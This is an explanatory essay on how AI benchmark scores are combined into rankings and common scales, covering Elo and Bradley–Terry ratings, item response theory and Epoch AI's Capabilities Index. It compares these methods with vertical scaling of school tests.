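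For the suites that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but, on average, doesn't change their order. It in effect gives the task less weight, so the search shows how much the overall ranking depends on the weights. For the suites that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and looked for the weaker models whose addition would most change the order within that top fifth.

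The more diverse suites were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that swapped places was 0.96 among suites that average scores and 0.61 among those that use win rates, although missing results made the win-rate estimates rougher. The Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks ranged from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed 54% of its pairs. GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and the search reversed 11%.

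These are worst cases, because the search could replace about 99% of the answers in a task, which practically deletes it. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of the answers in every task, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. That is still considerable, and one model moved almost half the length of the table. This sensitivity matters because nobody has a principled reason to weight the tasks equally. A suite of similar tasks avoids the problem only because it covers less.

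### Train-before-test

Benchmarks may disagree partly because models have had different amounts of preparation. One model may have seen thousands of questions in a test's format during training, while another has seen hardly any. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this difference in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* by giving every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it.

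The study used 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which meant training 1,464 separate versions. It compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Without the extra training, the average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, meaning they ranked roughly one pair of models in four in opposite orders. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about one pair in eight. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55, close to the average for all benchmarks, to 0.84.

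The extra training might have created the agreement artificially. But for models without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests), the researchers could predict the rankings after the extra training well from how accurately each model predicted ordinary text before it, with an average tau of 0.78. The check is less reassuring for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, because their average tau was only 0.51.

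The choice of training material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of several collections, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. They propose training the model on a single worked example and then on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it when it gives the answer that most of its attempts agree on. Using a different initial example changed the score by less than one point.

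Wang and Heckel then applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions had outscored the original by 27 points on average, but the gap almost disappeared once the method was applied. DeepSeek's version, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept its lead. If these results hold more widely, many published gains in reasoning came mostly from familiarity with the test.

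How we combine rankings matters less when they agree. But Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters, far below the size of today's leading systems. Their method is also hard to apply widely, because many companies don't let outsiders retrain their models and many newer benchmarks have no training questions. And it shows which model would do best after preparation, which is useful to a company that plans to adapt one, but most users don't adapt the models they use.

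### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Chess players also need a common scale, and they get one from the results of games. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The odds of A beating B are therefore s_A to s_B. Elo ratings express the same idea on a logarithmic scale. If R is a player's rating,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

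A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that Bradley–Terry strengths form a ratio scale. The scale has a true zero, since a player of strength zero would lose every game, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against every opponent. For example, if a player's strength rises from 2 to 4, their odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1 against an opponent of strength 1, and from 1:4 to 1:2 against an opponent of strength 8. Elo ratings have no true zero, so they form only an interval scale.

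On preference leaderboards such as Arena, each contest is a vote. People compare answers from two models and choose the better one, and the site calculates ratings from the votes. A 100-point lead means voters choose the leading model's answer about 64% of the time, excluding ties. This measures voters' preferences, which may depend on an answer's tone or length.

The odds that one competitor beats another also don't measure how much better it is. Lewis gives the example of a model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests, which is odds of about 1,000 to 1, or a gap of 1,200 Elo points. This doesn't mean the winner is 1,000 times better at coding. A runner who is always 2% faster than a rival wins every race, so the odds are infinite even though the difference in speed is small.

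The odds of winning depend on how much luck the contest involves as well as on the gap in ability. In Lewis's example, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, but one who notices only differences of 50% will choose between them almost at random. In the Bradley–Terry model, halving the randomness of a contest squares the odds, so odds of 32 to 1 become about 1,000 to 1 even though neither competitor has changed. For the same reason, if each year's model gains 100 points over the last, the odds are improving steadily, but ability may not be improving at a steady rate.

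### Turning benchmarks into contests

One proposal is to treat each benchmark as a round of matches in which every model plays every other. The model with the higher score wins each match, and the results determine the ratings. This avoids having to combine scores in different units, and it works even when models have taken different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

Rating models by their pairwise wins also discards the size of each win. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 83, but the two wins would count equally. A model that came first on every benchmark would have no finite rating, because it would never have lost.

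Since the ratings use only the order of the scores, Arrow's theorem applies to them too. When every model has taken every test, Bradley–Terry strengths rank the models by total wins, so adding the fourth model in Zhang and Hardt's example would again push model 2 ahead of model 1. In the circle of A, B and C, all three models would get the same strength, and the ratings would predict even odds for each match, although one model in each pair wins two times out of three.

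Comparing systems item by item keeps more of the information. *Better than Average* (2021) recommends this for language systems instead of comparing their averages. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that with only two systems, a system's Bradley–Terry strength is the share of items on which it does better. Suppose that on a test of 100 items, each marked out of 100, one system scores a point lower than the other on 99 items and 100 points higher on the last. It has the higher average but does better on only one item. The item-by-item comparison gives the better answer if the last item is faulty, but the average does if the points stand for something that adds up, such as money earned.

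Lewis describes another version that treats the benchmark as the model's opponent and each correct answer as a win. A score of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1, and a score of 33% gives odds of 1 to 2, so the first model is twice as strong. Unlike the geometric mean of scores, the geometric mean of these odds gives the same order whether we count successes or failures. In the opening example, the mean odds are 1 for A and about 0.8 for B, which puts A ahead again. Lewis objects that, as with raw scores, strength at answering the questions may not rise in step with the underlying ability. The odds also depend on how hard the benchmark is, so we can't put models that took different tests on one scale without estimating each test's difficulty, as item response theory does.

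## Estimating a common scale from overlapping results

Schools often have to compare students who sat different exams. One way to do this is item response theory, a branch of test statistics that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together, from the same answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses it for mathematics problems, where the chance that model i solves problem j is

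P(correct) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the problem's difficulty, and aⱼ is the problem's discrimination, which determines how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem.

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. A problem counts as hard if able models fail it, and a model counts as able if it solves hard problems, so both must be estimated together. A computer can do this much as it would solve a set of simultaneous equations, by searching for the values that best fit all the answers at once.

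Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues applied the idea to whole benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (November 2025). They treated each benchmark as a single question and used a model's percentage score in place of its chance of answering correctly. Many benchmarks publish only average scores, so an analysis of individual questions would have excluded them. Three of the five authors work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research and has its own models on the scale.

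### One equation for every score

The equation is nearly the same as the one for single questions:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. Each model has the same C on every benchmark, and each benchmark has the same D and α for every model. Using a single C for everything a model can do is a large simplification, which Ho and colleagues made deliberately to see how well the simplest version would work.

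They chose the S-shaped curve σ because scores should rise roughly in line with capability, except where a test is far too hard or far too easy. Statisticians call such an assumed curve a link function. It supplies the assumption about item difficulty that was missing for tests P and Q. The score rises with capability at a rate of α × score × (1 − score). This assumes that items cluster around D, more tightly when α is larger, and thin out evenly on both sides.

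The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same equation. On this index, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. But ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives different expected scores for them.

| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
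| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that improves from 145 to 150 on the common scale should gain 10 points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. The raw scores could not provide this conversion between gains on the two benchmarks, which changes along the scale. Between 160 and 170, the same equation gives a gain of about 11 points on WeirdML but only about 4 on ARC-AGI, because models at that level have already solved nearly all of ARC-AGI.

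### How overlap links two tests

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test if another model has taken both tests and so links them. Suppose all slopes are 1 and model X scores 88% on an easy test with difficulty 0. Since σ(2) is 0.88, X has a capability of about 2. If X scores 50% on a harder test, that test must have a difficulty of about 2.

Model Y has taken only the harder test, where it scored 27%. Since σ(−1) is 0.27, Y's capability is 1 below that test's difficulty, or about 1. Y should therefore score about 73% on the easy test. Model Z has taken only the easy test and scored 62%, which gives it a capability of about 0.5. So Y ranks above Z, although they have no test in common.

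The comparison depends entirely on X, the only model that took both tests. If X scored low on the harder test by chance and should have scored 62%, then the test's difficulty is 1.5, Y's capability falls to 0.5, and Y and Z are tied. The method therefore needs many shared models to give reliable comparisons.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible model and benchmark pairs without a score. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to link the benchmarks. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own testing, which used consistent set-ups, and others came from developers and outside leaderboards, whose set-ups varied. When a model had several scores on the same benchmark, the researchers used the highest.

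Few models may have scores on both an old test and a new one, and those scores may not help much in comparing the tests. In the scores Epoch AI has published from an early version of the ECI, only five models have results on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, and scores so near the top or bottom of a test carry little information. Other benchmarks of middling difficulty therefore have to provide most of the connection between the two. Developers tend to drop old tests as soon as they saturate, which makes such connections harder to build.

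### Choosing a zero and a unit

To fit the equation, Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusted these values to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty for extreme values, because otherwise the estimated capability of a model with perfect scores on all its tests would have no upper limit. The calculation takes a few seconds.

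The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them, much as Celsius chose the freezing and boiling points of water. If we add 5 to every capability and every difficulty, the gaps between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. If we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, α(C − D) again stays the same.

The researchers used WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, as the reference and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. This doesn't mean GPT-5 is 66% more capable, because zero is only the difficulty of WinoGrande. Using other benchmarks as the reference changed the estimates very little.

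Epoch AI sets the ECI's scale with two models, stretching and shifting the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that an ECI value has no meaning by itself. Differences between values are supposed to be meaningful, with a 10-point gain meaning the same anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed link function.

### How well the scale predicts scores

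Ho and colleagues tested the method by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. R², a measure on which 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, was 0.86, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. That is a good result for an equation that describes each model with a single number. With errors of this size, the scale can easily distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5 but often can't predict which of two close rivals will do better on a particular test. In the early version of the ECI, Claude Opus 4.1 without extra thinking and o3-mini at medium effort both scored 138.6, but they scored 40% and 64% on OTIS Mock AIME.

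The predictions were just as good when the researchers replaced the S-shape with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% (R² = 0.87). They therefore don't depend much on the exact link function, but they also don't show which function is right.

The estimated difficulties mostly look sensible. For example, FrontierMath Tier 4 came out much harder than a test of whether models can predict how objects will move in simple physical scenes. The method can therefore roughly compare the difficulty of tests in different subjects, which raw scores could not do. The estimates reflect difficulty for the models in the data, and people might rank the tests differently.

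It is more impressive if the scale can predict results on tests that had no part in building it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, has measured time horizons for many models, and its tests were not among the 38 benchmarks. Using about 60% of the models that had both measurements, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They then checked it on the other 40% and found an R² of 0.85. The line corresponds to

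time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5.

Single benchmarks usually did worse. GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but for only about ten models. Five other benchmarks beat the combined scale, also with few models, so their results could easily be luck.

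This is evidence against the strong claim that no comparison between benchmarks means anything, because a meaningless combined number should not predict results on a separate set of tasks. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from an R² of 0.85. Nearly everything about AI models improved over the same few years, so any two measures of ability will correlate strongly. A stricter test would check whether the scale still ranks models by time horizon when they were released at about the same time.

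Developers may also train their models to do well on famous tests, which could distort the scale. The researchers compared nine recent benchmarks whose results leading developers had published with ten that no leading developer had reported. Models came out only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the usual pace. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size. This suggests that optimising for tests hasn't badly distorted the scale, although 19 benchmarks can reveal only a fairly large effect.

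### The trend and the speed-up of 2024

Once all the models are on one scale, a chart can cover a much longer period than any single test allows. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that were the most capable yet when they came out. That yearly increase is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By the formula above, it multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

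The figure does not depend heavily on which benchmarks go into the scale. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

In that longer record, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above an early version of GPT-3, and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4, although many users found the later improvement less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that users had grown used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is unreliable because so few scores exist for it. A unit may also not represent the same difference in capability at every point on the scale, in which case comparing 0.6 with 1.0 means little.

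To look for changes of pace, the researchers used a program to fit two straight lines and find the date where they meet, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

They also tested the detector on simulated data with a known pace of progress. With a realistic amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the pace was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. With so many false alarms, the detector can help researchers decide where to look, but its results are weak evidence on their own.

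In later work on the ECI, Epoch AI used a better check. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the record and compared how well each predicted the scores of models released over the next six months. Two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that steepen gradually did nearly as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

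Epoch AI's update, based on data from September 2026, puts the pace at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The ratio is larger than 1.95 partly because the update sorts models by type rather than by date. An earlier Epoch AI analysis divided the record at April 2024 and found a pace of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it, close to the original result.

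These findings are ratios of speeds, so they need only an interval scale. It is less certain whether they describe AI progress in general, because the ECI relies heavily on mathematics and programming. In the April 2026 study, a separate index based only on WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only a year of results from before the first reasoning models.

### Where the estimates are weakest

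The method works badly for new tests that hardly any model can do. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.6 and scores 2% on a new test. The equation gives the test a difficulty of about 6.5 if the slope is 1, but only about 4.5 if the slope is 2. Nobody can tell which is right until some models score well. Ho and colleagues think this probably makes their estimates for the newest benchmarks too high. In late 2025 they judged the hardest benchmarks to be well beyond the best models, and less than a year later GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath.

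A similar problem arises near the top of a test. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates it with a simplified version of the equation. A score of 50% on Tier 4 implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, but a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. GPT-6 Astra's ECI, estimated from many benchmarks, was 166 soon after its release, so converting its Tier 4 score alone would have overestimated it by at least 10 points. The simplified equation is least reliable at the extremes, as its author warns, which is a good reason not to convert scores there.

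The choice of benchmarks also determines how much each subject counts, even though the equation converts scores into a common unit. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the halves together would get about twice the weight of the original, even though no model had answered any new questions. MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions enter the calculation as one score, and so do the few dozen problems of a much smaller test. Analyzing individual questions instead of benchmark scores would avoid this.

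Because the computer fits all the values together, new results can also change the scores of old models. In the early version of the ECI, the June 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.2 and o3 at high effort scored 144.3. By September 2026 the order had reversed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 145.8 and o3 at 147.1, although neither model had changed. This reversal matters less than it may seem, because the later estimates have overlapping 90% intervals. Old models' scores can also shift in this way on win-rate leaderboards.

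### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI runs the ECI independently of Google DeepMind. It now fits the equation with a Bayesian method, which finds a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the average of that range, and a 90% interval shows how uncertain it is. The method also estimates each benchmark's noise separately, so that noisier benchmarks have less influence.

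To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment for differences between the tests' scoring ranges. Scores outside this range also count, but only for models that meet this condition. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and tries to reduce the resulting bias by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report unfavorable scores too.

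The number of benchmarks has grown slowly. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives 41 as of mid-2026, and the website Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, now gives more than fifty. The values below come from the September 2026 data.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
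| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The two fixed models have no interval because they define the scale. GPT-5 is clearly ahead of GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 Pro is clearly ahead of GPT-5. But Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the index doesn't show which is better.

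Scores rose quickly in the autumn. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By late in the year, Globaia showed a record of 174. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models up to June, predicted about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The record was at the top of that interval and, at 14 points a year, about five months ahead of the trend.

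None of these numbers measures how useful a model is at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores, but none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

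## Whether steps on the common scale are equal

Epoch AI tells users that the ECI is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend should mean faster progress. Epoch AI doesn't claim that everything else people care about rises linearly with the index. When it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so equal gains on the index corresponded to increasingly large gains in hours.

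Lewis thinks that the index puts models in roughly the right order but that benchmark scores can't show whether its steps are equal. Lewis suspects that the step sizes are by-products of the method, which could explain why GPT-5 impressed many users less than the scale implied. But sparse early data could also explain their reaction, so the case against equal steps depends mainly on how Epoch AI calculates them.

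### The curve sets the size of each step

Epoch AI converts scores into capabilities by assuming a link function, the S-shaped logistic curve. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The curve places the first model 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, the second level with it and the third 2 units above, so the gap between the second and third models is twice the gap between the first and second. These units come entirely from the curve, and a different curve would give different ones.

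Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, on which every percentage point counts the same. The table compares the two curves, both scaled so that the rise from 27% to 50% equals 1.

| Rise in score | Size on the logistic curve | Size on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| 88% to 95% | 0.95 | 0.30 |

If a company's models climbed one row a year, their progress would look nearly steady on the logistic curve, but on the straight line it would appear to slow to less than a third of its original pace.

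Real scores have not shown which curve is right. Ho and colleagues found that the two curves predicted left-out scores about equally well, although the logistic curve did better on AIC, another common measure of fit.

Chess officials once faced the same choice. Lewis explains that Elo ratings originally used a curve based on the normal distribution, which predicted fewer upsets than happened. Officials replaced it with the logistic curve, which predicts more. For AI, the corresponding evidence would be scores near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most, but those scores are too noisy to help.

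Lewis considers this first problem fairly minor. Most plausible curves are nearly straight in the middle, so changing the curve would alter small gaps between models but would not change the overall picture much. As an illustration, Lewis replaced each model's ECI with its rank and found that the two had a correlation of about 0.97.

We can learn little about the size of the steps from that correlation, however, because rank is a very poor measure of progress. A company with a much stronger model in reserve could raise the top rank by one place by releasing it all at once, or by 100 places by releasing 100 small upgrades on the way to it. Since even ranks correlate this well with the ECI, a high correlation between two scales can't show that either has equal steps.

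IQ tests have the same problem. In the classical method, psychologists rank people by their total scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of people gets 115, and someone who outscores 98% gets about 130. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal because psychologists chose a bell curve, and nobody has shown that they represent equal differences in intelligence.

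### Every benchmark needs the same curve

A more serious objection, from Lewis, is that Epoch AI assumes the curve relating capability to score has the same underlying shape on every benchmark. Epoch AI lets each benchmark have its own difficulty and slope, and corrects for guessing and faulty questions. But it still assumes that going from 50% to 73% takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%, whether the benchmark consists of chess puzzles, science questions or coding tasks. Lewis sees no reason to expect this. Epoch AI's charts of scores against the ECI look more S-shaped for some benchmarks than for others, although the data are too sparse to identify the exact shapes.

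A short calculation shows how much depends on such conventions. Suppose the best model's capability C is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in successive years. We can define a second scale, K = e^C, on which the same models stand at 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, and convert each benchmark's difficulty in the same way, E = e^D. If all slopes are 1, then

score = σ(C − D) = K / (K + E)

The two scales predict the same scores. A model with C = 1 should score 27% on a benchmark with D = 2, and so should a model with K = 2.7 on a benchmark with E = 7.4. But progress is steady on the first scale and accelerates on the second. Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths are related in the same way. Epoch AI uses a scale like C because the convention is to describe a model's chances by the difference between capability and difficulty, but it could have used their ratio instead.

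The choice widens if the curves don't need to share a shape. Mokken scaling assumes little more than that better models tend to score higher on every item. The results then fit equally well after any stretching or squeezing of the scale that keeps the models in order, so only the models' order is meaningful. This part of Lewis's argument is mathematically true, and more data of the same kind would not change it.

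But if the curves share a known shape, the method works well. In *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, Briggs simulated pupils in four school grades whose average ability rose by 0.8, then 0.6, then 0.4. Each grade took a different test that shared half its questions with the next grade's. The estimated gains were 0.82, 0.57 and 0.40. However, Briggs generated the pupils' answers with the same curve that the analysis assumed, and nobody knows whether answers on real benchmarks follow the assumed curve so closely.

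### The Rasch model

The simplest form of item response theory gives every question the same slope. Statisticians call this the one-parameter model, and it is mathematically almost identical to the Rasch model. If θ is a test-taker's ability and b is a question's difficulty, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

A one-unit gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on every question. It raises a 50% chance to 73% and a 5% chance to about 12.5%. The gain therefore means the same thing everywhere on the scale, just as a 100-point Elo lead means the same odds at every level of chess.

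The same gain in ECI points changes the odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks, because the benchmarks have different slopes. With Epoch AI's slopes, a gain of 5 points multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. In *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Modeling to the Creation of a Vertical Score*, Briggs and Weeks (2009) agree that equal intervals are more plausible, at least in theory, with the one-parameter model, which gives every item the same slope. They also report that earlier researchers got poor results when they used this model to link school tests of different difficulty, mainly because the model doesn't account for lucky guesses.

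In principle, Epoch AI could build an index using only benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis thinks this would be hard, and points out that a good fit would prove little if someone had picked the benchmarks because they fit. Even if it worked, the steps would be equal in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, but not necessarily in the ability behind the answers. Lewis compares this to running speed in football. Speed has a ratio scale, and faster players are better, other things being equal, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

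Better statistics can't close that gap, in the ECI or in almost any test. The gap matters here because Epoch AI describes the ECI as a measure of "a broad, underlying capability". It wouldn't matter if people treated the ECI only as a summary of benchmark results.

Lewis traces these worries to the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued that test researchers assume mental abilities are quantities and build that assumption into their statistical models without testing it. Michell also pointed out that, oddly, perfect tests would remove the equal steps these models produce. If each test were perfectly sharp, every AI model above a certain level would score 100% on it and every one below that level would score 0%, so the results would show only the order of the AI models.

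Lewis's partial answer is that a perfectly sharp test gives less information than one on which the chance of success rises gradually, so it isn't necessarily a better measurement. But a gradual rise is informative only if it reflects ability. If it comes from ambiguous questions or other noise, the size of the steps depends partly on how noisy the tests are.

### When the tests change along with the models

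Like designers and developers, Epoch AI prefers to include unsaturated benchmarks, so its collection of tests changes as models improve.

This could hide a change of pace. Lewis imagines that AI progress is slowing while each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last. Models would still go from low scores to high ones on each benchmark in about the same time, so progress would look steady. It would also look steady if it were speeding up while new benchmarks covered wider ranges. Steady progress could look like a slowdown if the ranges widened, or like an acceleration if they narrowed.

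Ho and colleagues designed their method to deal with this, since it estimates each benchmark's slope from models scored on several tests. But this works only if it uses the right curve. Suppose a company's models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on an old test in successive years. A harder test then comes out. The last two models score 27% and 50% on it, and the next year's model scores 73%.

On the logistic curve, the two models that scored 88% and 95% on the old test are 0.95 units apart. The 23 points between them on the new test therefore equal 0.95 units, as does the next model's 23-point gain. By this measure, the company has improved by about one unit every year. On the straight line, the same two models are only 0.30 units apart, so the next model's gain is also only 0.30 units, and progress has slowed to less than a third of its early pace. The new test covers about as wide a range as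 the old one if the logistic curve is used, but less than a third of that range if the straight line is used.

The example exaggerates the danger, because only two models link its two tests, and both score near the maximum on the old one. The ECI uses many benchmarks, and some of them link models in the middle of the range, where the choice of curve matters less. Still, there is little overlap between old and new benchmarks.

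Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes in the equation about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones, and suggests that this may partly explain the apparent speed-up of 2024. But the newer tests may really separate models more sharply, in which case the equation may have handled them correctly. Or the older tests may only look less sharp because most of the models in the data are recent and score close to the maximum on them. Lewis calls the analysis "far from conclusive", and it doesn't show that changes in the tests have distorted the index.

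### What happened with school tests

Schools have tried for a century to put children of different ages on one scale. A test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, so researchers give neighbouring grades some of the same questions and use those shared questions to link the tests. They call this vertical scaling, and Lewis considers it the closest human equivalent of the ECI.

Bond and Lang (2012) showed in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* how much the choice of scale can matter, using the reading scores of American children from kindergarten to third grade, when children are about nine. On the published scale, Black children scored 0.25 standard deviations below white children in kindergarten and 0.61 below them in third grade, so the gap seemed to have more than doubled.

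Bond and Lang then rescaled the scores in ways that kept them in the same order. Some of the new scales showed no growth in the gap, and others showed twice as much as the published scale. Estimates of the gap in third grade alone were much more stable, between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations. The growth of the gap depended on how much a point at kindergarten level was worth compared with a point at third-grade level, and this could not be determined from the children's answers.

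Bond and Lang explain the difficulty with an invented test of three skills, such as reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading. The test shows which skills each child has mastered, but not whether learning to read is a bigger step than learning the alphabet. In the example, the gap between two groups of 20 children could be anything from 0 to 1.20 standard deviations, depending on the value given to each step. In a later paper, they say that order alone places only "uninformative" limits on how much the gap grows, and they discuss scales tied to how children fare as adults.

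Lewis says that, depending on the method, vertical scaling can make children's progress appear either to accelerate or to stall as they go through school. The evidence on average growth is less dramatic. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) compared the scales of 16 US states for grades 3 to 8. The average yearly gain fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8 in reading, and from 0.53 to 0.33 in mathematics. Growth slowed with age in 15 of the 16 states in reading and 14 in mathematics.

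The size of the gains varied far more between states. Between grades 7 and 8, reading scores rose by 0.13 standard deviations in Arizona and 0.59 in New Mexico. A teaching programme that raised scores by 0.20 standard deviations would equal about a year and a half of progress in Arizona but only a third of a year in New Mexico. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in teaching or in what the tests covered.

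Two states had also altered their scales by hand. When they first linked their tests, the average score in one grade was lower than in the grade below, so they raised the higher grade's scores to fit a smooth trend. Dadey and Briggs observe that if such changes are legitimate, a state could produce any pattern of growth it wanted. They take this to suggest that the scales show only the order of scores.

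Using results from a single state removes the differences in teaching and test content. Briggs and Weeks built eight scales from the same Colorado reading tests, and experts could defend each one. Schools ranked in much the same order on all eight by their estimated contribution to pupils' progress, but the precision of the estimates varied considerably. *The Impact of Vertical Scaling Decisions on Growth Interpretations* also compared eight scales built from Colorado reading tests and found that growth slowed with age on all of them. How it slowed depended on how far each scale stretched or compressed the scores.

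The choice of linking questions also affects how large the steps appear. *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling* (Student, Briggs and Davis, 2025) linked mathematics tests for grades 3 to 7 in three ways. The gains between grades looked much larger when the linking questions came from the higher grade than when they came from the lower one, and a mixture gave results in between.

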